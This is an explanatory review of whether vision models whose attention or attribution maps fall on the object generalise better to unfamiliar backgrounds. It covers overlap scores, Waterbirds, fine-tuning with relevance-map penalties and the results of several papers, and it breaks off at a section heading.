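# Does attention on the object make vision models generalise better, and how can it be tested?

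## The question and its measures

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns labels for it, usually with a confidence for each. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial classifier, ClarifAI.com. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99, followed by "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The labels for a second seaside photograph included "mammal" but not "cow".

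The obvious explanation is that the classifier relied on the pasture. Many people infer from this that a model whose attention weight falls on the animal rather than the grass does not rely on the background, and so should also cope with beaches. It is an open question whether attention on the object makes vision models generalise better to scenes without the usual context, and what experiment could show it. The definitions matter because results that seem to conflict often come from different maps, different scores or different senses of "make".

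(Three photographs and a closed commercial system prove little by themselves. But Beery and colleagues also trained classifiers on images from automatic wildlife cameras, and the error rate went from 19% at camera locations in the training set to 41% at new ones.)

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of such failures. Of all the decision rules a network could implement, only some fit the training images. A subset of those also works on new images from the same distribution, which is what an ordinary benchmark measures. A smaller subset keeps working when the test images differ systematically from the training images. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails on the systematically different images. People also commonly use the word for the cue behind the rule, such as grass in images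 of cows, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

Their toy example has no background. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes around, because it had learned location. A network using that rule could still produce an attention map that falls on every star. So "shortcut-free attention", meaning attention that falls on the object and not on its context, only describes a map and doesn't prove that the model uses no shortcut.

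A shortcut can enter a vision model through the backbone or the readout. The backbone is the network that turns an image into features, a list of numbers. The readout is the final classifier, often a single linear layer, that turns those features into a label. The backbone may fail to encode a cow's shape, or it may encode the shape well while the readout puts most of its weight on the grass. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the whole model's accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data, here mainly in background or context.

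### From patches to an attention map

"Attention" in this setting is a set of numbers that certain networks compute on the way to an answer. The networks are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced for image classification at scale. Their design works like this:

1. Cut the image into square patches. An image of 224×224 pixels with patches of 16×16 gives a 14×14 grid, so 196 patches.
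2. Multiply the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, and add a vector that encodes the patch's position.
3. Put one extra learned vector at the front. This is the class token, or CLS, and it corresponds to no part of the image.
4. Pass all 197 vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the "Base" size). In each layer a self-attention step mixes information across positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.
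5. Take the CLS vector after the last layer as the summary of the image, and hand it to the readout.

The map comes out of the self-attention step. At every position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by a learned linear map. The weight with which position $i$ draws on position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

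where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to one. The output at position $i$ is then the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Take the row that belongs to CLS, keep the entries for the patches, lay them back on the 14×14 grid, and the result is a CLS attention map.

A model produces many such maps per image, because each layer runs several attention operations ("heads") in parallel, each with its own weights. *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) uses the last layer and averages over all heads. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), the paper that first drew wide notice to these maps, instead scores the best single head, and its pictures show different heads of one layer highlighting different objects or parts. The choice of layer also matters. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared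 models layer by layer and found that the late maps of models trained with labels or captions fit objects much worse than those of self-supervised models (which train on images alone), while the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. A claim about a model's attention therefore needs to specify the layer and how the heads were treated.

A high attention weight at the cow's position means that CLS draws heavily on the vector stored there. By the last layer, that vector has been mixed repeatedly with vectors from other positions and can carry information from the grass, an effect known as leakage. Removing the background before the network runs (early masking) can therefore give a different result from discarding the features at background positions afterwards (late masking). The CLS attention map is also computed entirely within the backbone, so two readouts trained on the same frozen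 backbone share the same map for a given image, even if one is robust and the other is very poor.

Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, are computed after training and estimate how much each region of the image influenced a particular output. They therefore depend on the readout as well as the backbone, and they can be computed even for networks without attention layers. Of the four methods that come up most often, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) uses three, and *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) studies how people perceive the fourth, Grad-CAM.

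- Input gradients take the absolute derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, in other words how fast the score would move if the pixel changed slightly.
- Integrated gradients accumulate such derivatives along a straight path from an all-zero image to the real one, and multiply the total by the difference between the two images at each pixel.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the prediction to produce a coarse, low-resolution map of the regions that matter for it.
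- Occlusion deletes one region at a time and records how far the output moves. Viviano and colleagues divide the image into a 15×15 grid and set one cell after another to zero.

Occlusion is the closest of these to an experiment on the model, because it changes the input and measures the response. Its drawback is that an image with a blank square in it is unlike anything in ordinary training data.

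### Three overlap scores

Attention overlap is the degree to which a map, of either kind, coincides with the object's bounding box or mask. Write $a_j$ for the weight on patch $j$ and $B$ for the set of patches inside the box. The simplest score is the share of the total weight that lies inside:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{j \in B} a_j}{\sum_{j} a_j}$$

For attribution maps this score goes back to *Score-CAM* (2019), under the name "energy-based pointing game". The older pointing game considers only the peak of the map:

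$$\text{hit} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_j a_j \in B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the hit rate is the average of this over a set of images. Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a set of patches $S$ by keeping only the highest weights, and then compares that set with the object:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap B|}{|S \cup B|}$$

Mass and hit can give opposite impressions of the same attention map. Suppose the object covers four patches of a 4×4 grid, with weights 0.16, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.14. One background patch has weight 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 is spread evenly over the other eleven patches, at about 0.018 each. The mass is 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.60, so most of the attention is on the object. However, the highest weight is on a background patch, so the map fails the hit measure. IoU is computed here from the top four patches, which are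 the background patch and three of the object's. The intersection with the object has three patches and the union has five, so the IoU is 3/5.

IoU also depends on the cut-off. If $S$ contains enough patches to hold 80% of the weight, instead of the top four, it includes the fourth object patch and the IoU of the same map becomes 4/5. The *Emerging Properties* paper keeps 60% of the attention mass, whereas Viviano and colleagues keep the same number of pixels as the expert's mask contains.

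None of the scores means much without a baseline. A uniform map on the 4×4 grid would have a mass of 0.25 because the object fills a quarter of the picture, and on close-up photographs a uniform map could score above 0.5. (The *Score-CAM* evaluation leaves out images in which the object takes up more than half the area.) *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* introduced DINO, a self-supervised method, and reported that its best head reached an IoU of 45.9% on the PASCAL VOC 2012 images. A supervised transformer of the same size reached 27.3%, only 5.3 points above the random baseline of 22.0%.

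### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Relating overlap to robustness requires images where the object and the context are known separately. The most common choice is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which include a pixel-level outline of each bird, and sorted the species into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) and landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from the Places dataset. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each type of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the type.

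Class and background together give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of them the model handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{y,\,b} \; \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{class } y, \text{ background } b)$$

The average can hide nearly everything of interest. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land are only 56 of 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. A model could get every one of them wrong at test time and lose about one point. They trained the same convolutional network, a ResNet-50, in the ordinary way under three regularisation settings:

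| Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default settings, to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass over the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The averages lie within four points of each other and the worst-group figures are more than fifty apart.

Several properties of Waterbirds limit what it can show. The rare combinations of bird and background do occasionally appear in training, so the test is milder than showing a cow on a beach to a model trained only on cows on grass. Because the birds are pasted onto backgrounds, the shortcut is always in a different part of the image from the object, which suits methods that work by location. The birds also tend to be near the centre, as Rammohan and colleagues point out, so a map that favoured the middle of every image would get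 an inflated overlap score. Finally, a box drawn around a bird includes some of the background. Measuring mass inside the box therefore counts attention on that background as attention on the bird, which a score based on the bird's outline would avoid.

Two families of pretrained backbone recur in this literature. DINOv2 models learn from images without labels or captions, and range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. CLIP models learn from pairs of images and text, so they can label a picture by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cow". OpenCLIP models are openly trained models of the same kind.

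The disagreement in the 4×4 example also occurs in real models. On Waterbirds, Rammohan and colleagues measured last-layer CLS attention, averaged over heads, against the birds' boxes. The Base-size OpenCLIP model had a mass of 0.480, and MAE, a model of the same size and patch size that trains by reconstructing images, had 0.474. Their hit rates were 0.166 and 0.879. In the OpenCLIP model, about half of the total weight was in the box, but the most heavily weighted patch was outside it in five images out of six. The choice of score therefore determines whether these two models rank close together or far apart on "attention on the object", and it could also determine whether a correlation with accuracy appears.

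### Four readings of "implies"

The belief that attention on the object implies better generalisation can mean at least four things, and different evidence counts against each.

| Reading | Claim | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction across models | Models with higher overlap tend to have higher OOD accuracy | No correlation over a broad set of models |
| Cause | Raising a model's overlap, other things equal, raises its OOD accuracy | An intervention that raises overlap and leaves accuracy where it was |
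| Sufficiency | Every model with high overlap is robust | One model with high overlap and poor worst-group accuracy |
| Necessity | Every robust model has high overlap | One robust model with low overlap |

Overlap between a model's attention and the object can predict generalisation without causing it. Better pretraining data, for example, might both sharpen a model's attention maps and improve its features. Overlap would then be a decent guide for choosing between existing models, but a training penalty that pushes attention onto the object would achieve nothing. Even if attention on the object does improve generalisation, it may not be sufficient. Moving attention off the water might remove some of a model's errors but leave others that come from a shortcut on the bird itself, such as its texture. Nor is it necessary if a backbone's attention spreads over the whole scene but the readout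 gives no weight to the background features. Overlap could therefore predict generalisation fairly well on average, even though some models with high overlap generalise poorly and some with low overlap generalise well.

Testing whether high overlap is sufficient or necessary for robustness also requires a cut-off for "high" and for "robust", and few papers state one. Without it, a defender of the belief can always reply to a counterexample that the overlap wasn't high enough.

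The readings are easy to confuse. Viviano and colleagues report that earlier researchers thought saliency maps could show that a model is not overfit, which is close to the sufficiency reading. They set out to test the hypothesis that models which generalise well have maps confined to the relevant features, which is the necessity reading applied to attribution maps. To do this, they train networks with penalties that discourage reliance on anything outside an expert's mask, and check whether the maps and the accuracy improve together. This design is most directly relevant to the causal reading.

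## The case for attention on the object

The belief rests on a simple argument, which is sound as far as it goes. Split an image into the object's pixels, $o$, and everything else, $b$. Suppose a classifier's output depends on the object's pixels alone:

$$f(o, b) = g(o)$$

Then for any two backgrounds $b$ and $b'$,

$$f(o, b) = g(o) = f(o, b')$$

If a classifier's scores depend on the object's pixels alone, a cow gets the same scores on a beach as on a pasture. This follows from the condition itself, so it holds for any kind of classifier and any amount of training data.

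Equal outputs can still be wrong, because $g$ could be a poor classifier. For accuracy to be equal too, the cut-out objects and their labels must have the same distribution in both settings. Cows cut out of beach photos, for example, must look like cows cut out of pasture photos, with the same breeds, poses and lighting. If this condition holds, the model is as accurate on images with unusual backgrounds as on ordinary test images. Waterbirds comes close to meeting it because its images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

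Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, extend the argument to models that depend on the background only slightly. They compare two images with the same object and different backgrounds. If the derivative of a model's output with respect to the background pixels is about zero, they argue, the output changes less between the two images than that of a model sensitive to everything. (They also bound the change in squared error by the change in the model's average output, but that bound is wrong as stated. Take labels of +1 and −1 in equal numbers. A model that outputs 0 on every familiar image, and +1 or −1 on unfamiliar ones with half of its answers right for each label, has the same average output on both. Its mean squared error still rises from 1 to 2.)

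Ignoring the background can lower accuracy on familiar images. Hong and colleagues prove that, on familiar data, the best predictor from part of the object can't beat the best predictor from the whole object. The same proof applies when the object is treated as part of the whole image. If cows tend to appear with pastures in the data, removing the pasture will either lower the best achievable accuracy on that data or leave it unchanged. Anyone who believes that attention on the object improves generalisation should therefore expect to lose a little accuracy on familiar images and gain some on unfamiliar ones.

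### The premise about maps

The argument so far does not involve attention. To apply it to a real model, we must also assume that if the model's attention map falls on the object, its output depends on the object alone.

A small example shows how this can fail. Let the object supply evidence $o$ between 0 and 1, let $b$ be the amount of water in the background, also between 0 and 1, and let the model's score for "waterbird" be

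$$s(o, b) = o + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(b - 0.5)}}$$

For a bird on open water, $b = 1$. The derivative of the score with respect to $o$ is 1, and with respect to $b$ it is about 0.066, so an input-gradient map puts about 94% of its weight on the object. Yet replacing the water with land, so that $b = 0$, lowers the score by 0.99, about as much as if the object's evidence had dropped from its maximum to zero. The derivative with respect to $b$ is small because the background term has saturated, so slightly more or less water hardly changes the score. The derivative version of the argument is therefore incomplete. It needs the derivative to stay near zero all the way from one background to the other, not just at one image.

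Occlusion and integrated gradients would detect this case, because both compare the image with a very different one. The premise is weaker for a CLS attention map, because of leakage and because the map doesn't include the readout.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, warn that a small region being enough for a confident answer is poor evidence that the model used that region in its original decision. They paired each of four random photographs with each of five random labels, and searched for a small set of pixels on which a vision transformer would give that label with over 90% confidence. They found one every time, even when the label had nothing to do with the photograph. They therefore judged their own method by its accuracy on shifted test sets.

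One can train a model until its attention map falls on the object, then measure its accuracy on unfamiliar images. A rise in accuracy would support the claim that attention on the object causes better generalisation, even if the map is an imperfect guide to what the model uses.

### Training on explanations

The method goes back to *Right for the Right Reasons*, by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), usually shortened to RRR. In the notation that Chefer and colleagues use for it, RRR adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

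$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} = \sum_{j} \bar{S}_j \left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \sum_{k} \log p_k\right)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $\bar{S}_j$ is 1 for pixels outside the object's mask and 0 inside it. The penalty is small when slight changes to the background have little effect on the probabilities. GradMask, a 2019 variant, penalises only the gradient of the correct class's score. Viviano and colleagues tried penalties of the same kind on X-rays.

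Chefer and colleagues saw two obstacles to using this on large vision transformers. Both methods apply the penalty throughout training, which takes a lot of compute, and input gradients are less stable for transformers than for convolutional networks. They therefore fine-tuned finished models (trained them briefly on a small extra set of images) and penalised a different map. In each layer, they multiplied every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, kept the positive values and averaged over heads. They then combined the layers by matrix multiplication and took the CLS row. Although it uses attention weights, the result is an attribution map because it depends on the class score.

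The fine-tuning has three aims:

- **Less relevance on the background.** The first term is the mean squared relevance at background positions.
- **More relevance on the foreground.** The second term is the mean squared distance from 1 (the maximum) at object positions. It gets a low weight, because a model that spread its relevance evenly over the object could not concentrate on the parts that identify it.
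- **Confident decisions.** The third term is the cross-entropy between the model's output and its own top class, which rewards the model for being surer of what it already predicts. In general, Chefer and colleagues report, accuracy collapses without some term of this kind while the maps come to resemble the masks.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,(2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$$

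with the same weights for every model.

The method needs little data. Chefer and colleagues used 1,500 training images from ImageNet, the field's standard collection of labelled photographs. They took three from each of 500 classes, half the total. The object masks came either from human annotators or from TokenCut, an automatic method built on a self-supervised transformer. They chose the learning rate by accuracy on a small set of ordinary ImageNet images, not on the shifted test sets.

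They fine-tuned seven vision transformers from three families. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Test set | Contents | Human masks | Automatic masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation | Familiar images | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | New images of the same kind | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ImageNet models tend to get wrong | +5.8 | +6.1 |
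| ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, sculptures and other renditions | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | +0.9 | +1.1 |

These results are close to what the dependence argument predicts. Accuracy falls slightly on familiar images and rises most on photographs with misleading or varied surroundings. It rises only a little on sketches, which often have no background to ignore. The gains also extend to classes outside the fine-tuning set. ViT-B, the Base-size model, gained 8.1 points on ImageNet-A for the 500 classes used in fine-tuning and the same amount for the other classes.

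The older penalties, RRR and GradMask, did less well than the new method in the same fine-tuning set-up. ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.0% to 17.5% with GradMask, 18.9% with RRR and 24.1% with the new method. But Chefer and colleagues had trouble finding settings at which the older penalties worked on transformers at all, so the comparison may understate how well they can perform.

Overlap also rose, with the mean IoU between the relevance maps and object masks increasing in all seven models, for instance from 58.3% to 65.8% in ViT-B. The intervention therefore raised both overlap and OOD accuracy, as the causal reading requires. The difficulty is that this reading also requires other things to be equal.

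### Which masks work best

Two later papers find that other masks guide a model better than an accurate outline of the object does. This is unexpected if reliance on the object's pixels is what matters, because an accurate outline should then be about the best guide.

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) argue that an outline treats every part of a bird alike, although the beak and wings identify it better than the rest. In their method, the language model GPT-4o-mini proposes visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak", and the segmentation system GroundedSAM searches the images for them. They keep a concept if it appears in more than 15% of a sample of 30 images per class, and also check that the concept regions cover enough of the object. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. The mask for each training image is the union of the concept regions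 found in it. The rest of the method closely follows Chefer and colleagues, with 1,500 images and a term for confident decisions, but it uses a different attribution method, AttnLRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer.

They tested on five OOD benchmarks: the four shifted sets in the table above and SI-Score, a synthetic set that varies the position, rotation and size of objects. To isolate the effect of the masks, they also ran their method with plain object masks:

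| Model and masks | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| ViT-B, object masks | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B, concept masks | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |
| DINOv2, before fine-tuning | 83.2% | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| DINOv2, object masks | 82.0% | 25.9% | 43.2% |
| DINOv2, concept masks | 83.6% | 27.9% | 43.9% |

Plain object masks account for most of the improvement, about eight of the ten points that ViT-B gains on ImageNet-A with concept masks. The extra gain from concept masks is harder to attribute to attention on the object, because these masks can include background. Elisha and colleagues give a branch behind a lorikeet and water around a duck as examples of useful context. The extra gain could come from concentrating on informative parts, from including some helpful context, or from both. Mean IoU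 with the object rose in all four models they tried (from 62.9% to 68.2% in ViT-B), but they report it only for the original and concept-guided versions, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The reported numbers also have problems. ViT-B with concept masks scores 54.3% on ObjectNet in the main results (averaged over five random choices of classes, with a standard deviation of 0.8) but 42.3% in the comparison of masks. Some results with one loss term removed also nearly match those in the earlier paper by Chefer and colleagues. Without the confidence term, ViT-B gets 17.96% on ImageNet-A and 43.09% on rotated objects, compared with 17.9% and 43.0% in the earlier paper. The two projects share code and a protocol, so similar starting points are expected, but near-identical results after training with different maps, masks and losses are more surprising. It would be unwise to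 rely on a two-point difference between mask types until someone replicates it.

Hong and colleagues go further and let the model learn its own masks. Their system, ALIGN, trains a classifier (a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network) together with a second network, the masker, which assigns each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The two take turns:

1. The masker looks for a region that makes the classifier confident in the correct label when only that region is visible, and unconfident when only the rest is visible. Extra terms keep the mask small and smooth.
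2. The classifier trains on the labels, with a further term that pulls its Grad-CAM map towards the current mask.

The classifier trains alone for the first 200 iterations, so that the masker has something sensible to work with.

One test bed is VLCS, four photograph collections that share five classes. Hong and colleagues train on one collection and test on each of the other three, which gives 12 pairs. Their headline result, from training on LabelMe and testing on Caltech101, is among the most favourable. ALIGN reached 96.63% on that pair, against 91.92% for the best competing method and 90.04% for ordinary training. ALIGN has the highest accuracy in 8 of the 12 pairs, but its average over all 12 is 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. In one pair, from SUN09 to Caltech101, it scores 7.6 points below ordinary training.

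The other test bed is Terra Incognita, the wildlife-camera images of Beery and colleagues, in which the model is trained on one camera location and tested on the others. This tests the belief more directly, because a new location puts the same species against a new background. ALIGN has the highest accuracy in only 1 of 12 pairs. Its average accuracy is 31.8%, against 31.1% for ordinary training, and the other three explanation-based methods in the comparison all do better. ALIGN looks stronger on AUC, where it has the best value in 6 of 12 pairs. AUC measures how well the scores rank the images rather than how often the top label is right. Even so, the gain is weakest on this test bed, where it should be largest if the dependence argument is right.

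ALIGN's evidence is also indirect because Hong and colleagues do not report how much the maps overlap with object masks. They evaluate the maps by deleting or keeping the highlighted pixels and recording how the prediction changes. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that training with learned masks can help than that attention on the object helps.

### Does accuracy follow overlap?

If better overlap caused better accuracy, the models whose overlap rose most should usually gain the most accuracy. The seven models of Chefer and colleagues allow a rough check. The correlation between the gain in mean IoU and the gain in accuracy comes to about 0.60 on ImageNet-A and 0.25 on ObjectNet, but with seven models from three families, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The two DeiT models had the smallest gains in overlap (about three points each) and the two smallest accuracy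 gains on ImageNet-A. But the large AugReg model, which had the largest gain in overlap (17.4 points), improved less on both test sets than ViT-B, whose overlap rose by 7.5 points.

A stronger check is to build the selection of regions into the network. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, ICCV 2025) adds a second pathway to a convolutional network, running from its late stages back towards the earlier ones. At each stage of this pathway, a small network keeps or discards the features at each position, and the classifier uses only those that remain. The class labels are the only supervision. On the bird datasets, an additional loss term gradually reduces the share of positions that the network may keep from 100% to 35% or 25%. Because the masking applies to features rather than pixels, it doesn't rule out leakage.

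Alshami and colleagues report overlap and worst-group accuracy side by side. Their overlap score is the mass of the Grad-CAM map, measured inside the bird's outline instead of a box. They use the ordinary Waterbirds (95%) and a harder version (100%) in which every training bird appears on its usual background. The network is ConvNeXt-tiny, and the AIM variants differ in how far back the second pathway runs and in how much area they keep:

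| Model | 100%: worst group | 100%: mass | 95%: worst group | 95%: mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 39.6% | 57.2% | 81.6% | 68.3% |
| AIM, back to stage 1, 25% kept | 73.6% | 60.1% | 91.2% | 77.1% |
| AIM, back to stage 1, 35% kept | 77.1% | 57.2% | 90.7% | 63.0% |
| AIM, back to stage 2, 25% kept | 74.0% | 58.0% | 92.7% | 75.0% |
| AIM, back to stage 2, 35% kept | 78.1% | 68.5% | 92.3% | 71.7% |

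The best variant on the harder dataset fits the belief well: its worst-group accuracy almost doubles while mass rises by 11 points. The variant that runs back to stage 1 and keeps 35% doesn't fit it. On the 100% version, its worst-group accuracy rises by 37.5 points with no change in mass, and on the 95% version, accuracy rises by 9.1 points while mass falls by 5.3. The baseline's mass on the harder dataset varies a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 6.0), so a small hidden increase is possible, but it would still be small compared with the very large gain in accuracy.

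One explanation is that Grad-CAM mass is too crude to measure the masks' effect. Another is that much of the gain comes from other parts of the design, such as the extra layers or the additional classification losses at each stage. Results from Alshami and colleagues suggest that the design matters a great deal. When they put the same mask-making networks into the ordinary forward pass, without the second pathway, accuracy on the CUB birds fell from 88.8% to 72.8% in one setting and from 88.7% to 84.0% in another. Either way, the large improvements in robustness do not depend on a higher overlap score.

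### What else the training changes

All four methods change more than the map, and the ablations of Chefer and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. They removed one loss term at a time and fine-tuned again:

| Loss terms | ViT-B, ImageNet-A | ViT-B, ObjectNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A | DeiT-B, ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 16.0% | 35.1% | 12.9% | 31.4% |
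| All three terms | 24.1% | 42.2% | 17.2% | 35.9% |
| Without the background term | 19.1% | 39.7% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
| Without the foreground term | 24.1% | 41.8% | 17.9% | 35.8% |
| Without the confidence term | 17.9% | 37.6% | 15.5% | 36.1% |

In favour of the belief, the background term matters far more than the foreground term. Removing it costs DeiT-B nearly the whole gain on ImageNet-A. ViT-B, however, keeps 4.6 of its 7.1 points on ObjectNet without it. (The foreground term still pulls the map towards the object in that run, so the remaining gain isn't evidence against the belief either.)

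The confidence term is more of a problem because it has nothing to do with location, yet without it ViT-B keeps only 1.9 points of its 8.1-point gain on ImageNet-A. DeiT-B does fine on ObjectNet without it, so its importance varies between models. The ablation doesn't include a run with the confidence term alone, so it's unclear how much ViT-B would gain from using 1,500 images only to reinforce its own predictions.

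The dependence argument also can't fully explain the pattern of gains. On the rotated objects of SI-Score, ViT-B improved from 39.1% to 46.2%, as large a gain as on ObjectNet. Rotating an object changes $o$ itself, so using only $o$ doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the rotation. The synthetic scenes may also contain backgrounds that mislead the original model, since the background term accounts for more than half of this gain. But the fine-tuning may equally have improved how the model processes the object.

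The cleanest way to separate the location of the mask from everything else is to repeat the whole procedure with masks that carry no information about the object. If such a model became just as robust, its gain could not come from attention on the object. The four papers compare as follows:

| Work | Overlap and OOD accuracy both reported? | Control with uninformative masks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
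| Chefer and colleagues | Yes, mean IoU of the relevance map | No |
| Elisha and colleagues | Yes, mean IoU of the relevance map | No, only concept masks against object masks |
| Hong and colleagues | No | Partly: image brightness as the mask, on familiar data |
| Alshami and colleagues | Yes, mass of the Grad-CAM map | None in the main text |

The brightness control of Hong and colleagues is the nearest thing to such a test. In place of the learned mask, they pulled the classifier's Grad-CAM map towards the brightness of the pixels, which has no particular connection with the object. They also tried masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation system. On familiar test images from the four VLCS collections, the accuracies were:

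| Target for the Grad-CAM map | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| SAM masks | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Learned masks | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

The brightness target beat the SAM masks on all four collections, and on VOC2007 it came within 0.01 points of the learned masks. It beat the SAM masks partly because, as Hong and colleagues found, they were often fragmented, nearly empty or on the wrong region, so they are not a fair stand-in for accurate object masks. Still, an arbitrary target nearly matched the best method on one dataset, so a gain in accuracy after training on explanations doesn't by itself show that the content of the explanations produced it. Hong and colleagues ran this comparison only on familiar images, where the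 dependence argument gives no reason to expect a gain. The same control on new camera locations would have been far more informative.

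## The case against reading generalisation from attention maps

Viviano and colleagues initially believed that saliency maps could expose a model that relies on the wrong features, but came to doubt it. Their ICLR 2021 paper is the original evidence against that belief. It reports overlap, measured with three different maps, and accuracy on shifted data for a ResNet-18 trained in six ways. A ResNet-18 has no attention layers, so the results concern attribution maps and apply to CLS attention maps only by analogy.

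### Three tasks with a planted shortcut

Viviano and colleagues trained the network with ten random seeds per method, on three tasks in which the shortcut reverses between training and test.

The synthetic task is to tell images with one cross from images with two. Every training image also contains a small box, in the bottom-left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom-right if there are two. In the test images, the box is in the opposite corner, so a model that classifies by the box's position gets all of them wrong.

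The second task is to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition come from PadChest and 10% from NIH, and the test set reverses these proportions. The mask is a circle that excludes only the edges of the image, because earlier models trained on these collections had often relied on the patient's shoulder.

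The third task is to detect pneumonia. The planted correlation is with the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks are boxes that mark the signs of pneumonia. Both X-ray tasks also have a version without the planted correlation.

The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that a random image with the condition scores higher than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model detects the hospital perfectly and nothing else. In training, its AUC is

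$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

and on the reversed test set it is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.10$$

An AUC far below 0.5 therefore suggests that the model depends heavily on the shortcut, and an AUC of 0.5 means that the model does no better than guessing.

### Four penalties and a control

All the methods use the masks only during training. The image is $x$, the mask is $m$ (1 inside, 0 outside), and $\tilde{x}$ is a copy of the image with the pixels outside the mask randomly shuffled.

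GradMask, in its original two-class form, penalises the effect of outside pixels on the gap between the two class scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradMask}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \left\| (1 - m) \cdot \frac{\partial\, |\hat{y}_0 - \hat{y}_1|}{\partial x} \right\|_2$$

With two classes, the squared gradient in RRR's penalty is closely related to GradMask's. Let $p$ be the probability of one class and $z$ the gap between the scores. Then

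$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1 - p)\big] = (1 - 2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

so the RRR penalty vanishes when the model is undecided and approaches the square of GradMask's gradient when it is confident.

ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, doesn't use gradients with respect to the image. It compares the network's late features, $h$, for the two versions of the image:

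$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ActDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \left\| h(\tilde{x}) - h(x) \right\|_2$$

This implements the dependence argument almost directly, because it trains the features to stay the same when the background changes. It also changes the background a lot, so it would detect a saturated background term like the one in the waterbird example. The adversarial method has the same aim, but it trains a second network to tell the two sets of features apart and trains the classifier to produce features that this network can't distinguish.

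The control, called Masked, has no penalty. It trains on the shuffled images $\tilde{x}$ and is tested on ordinary ones.

### Where overlap and accuracy part

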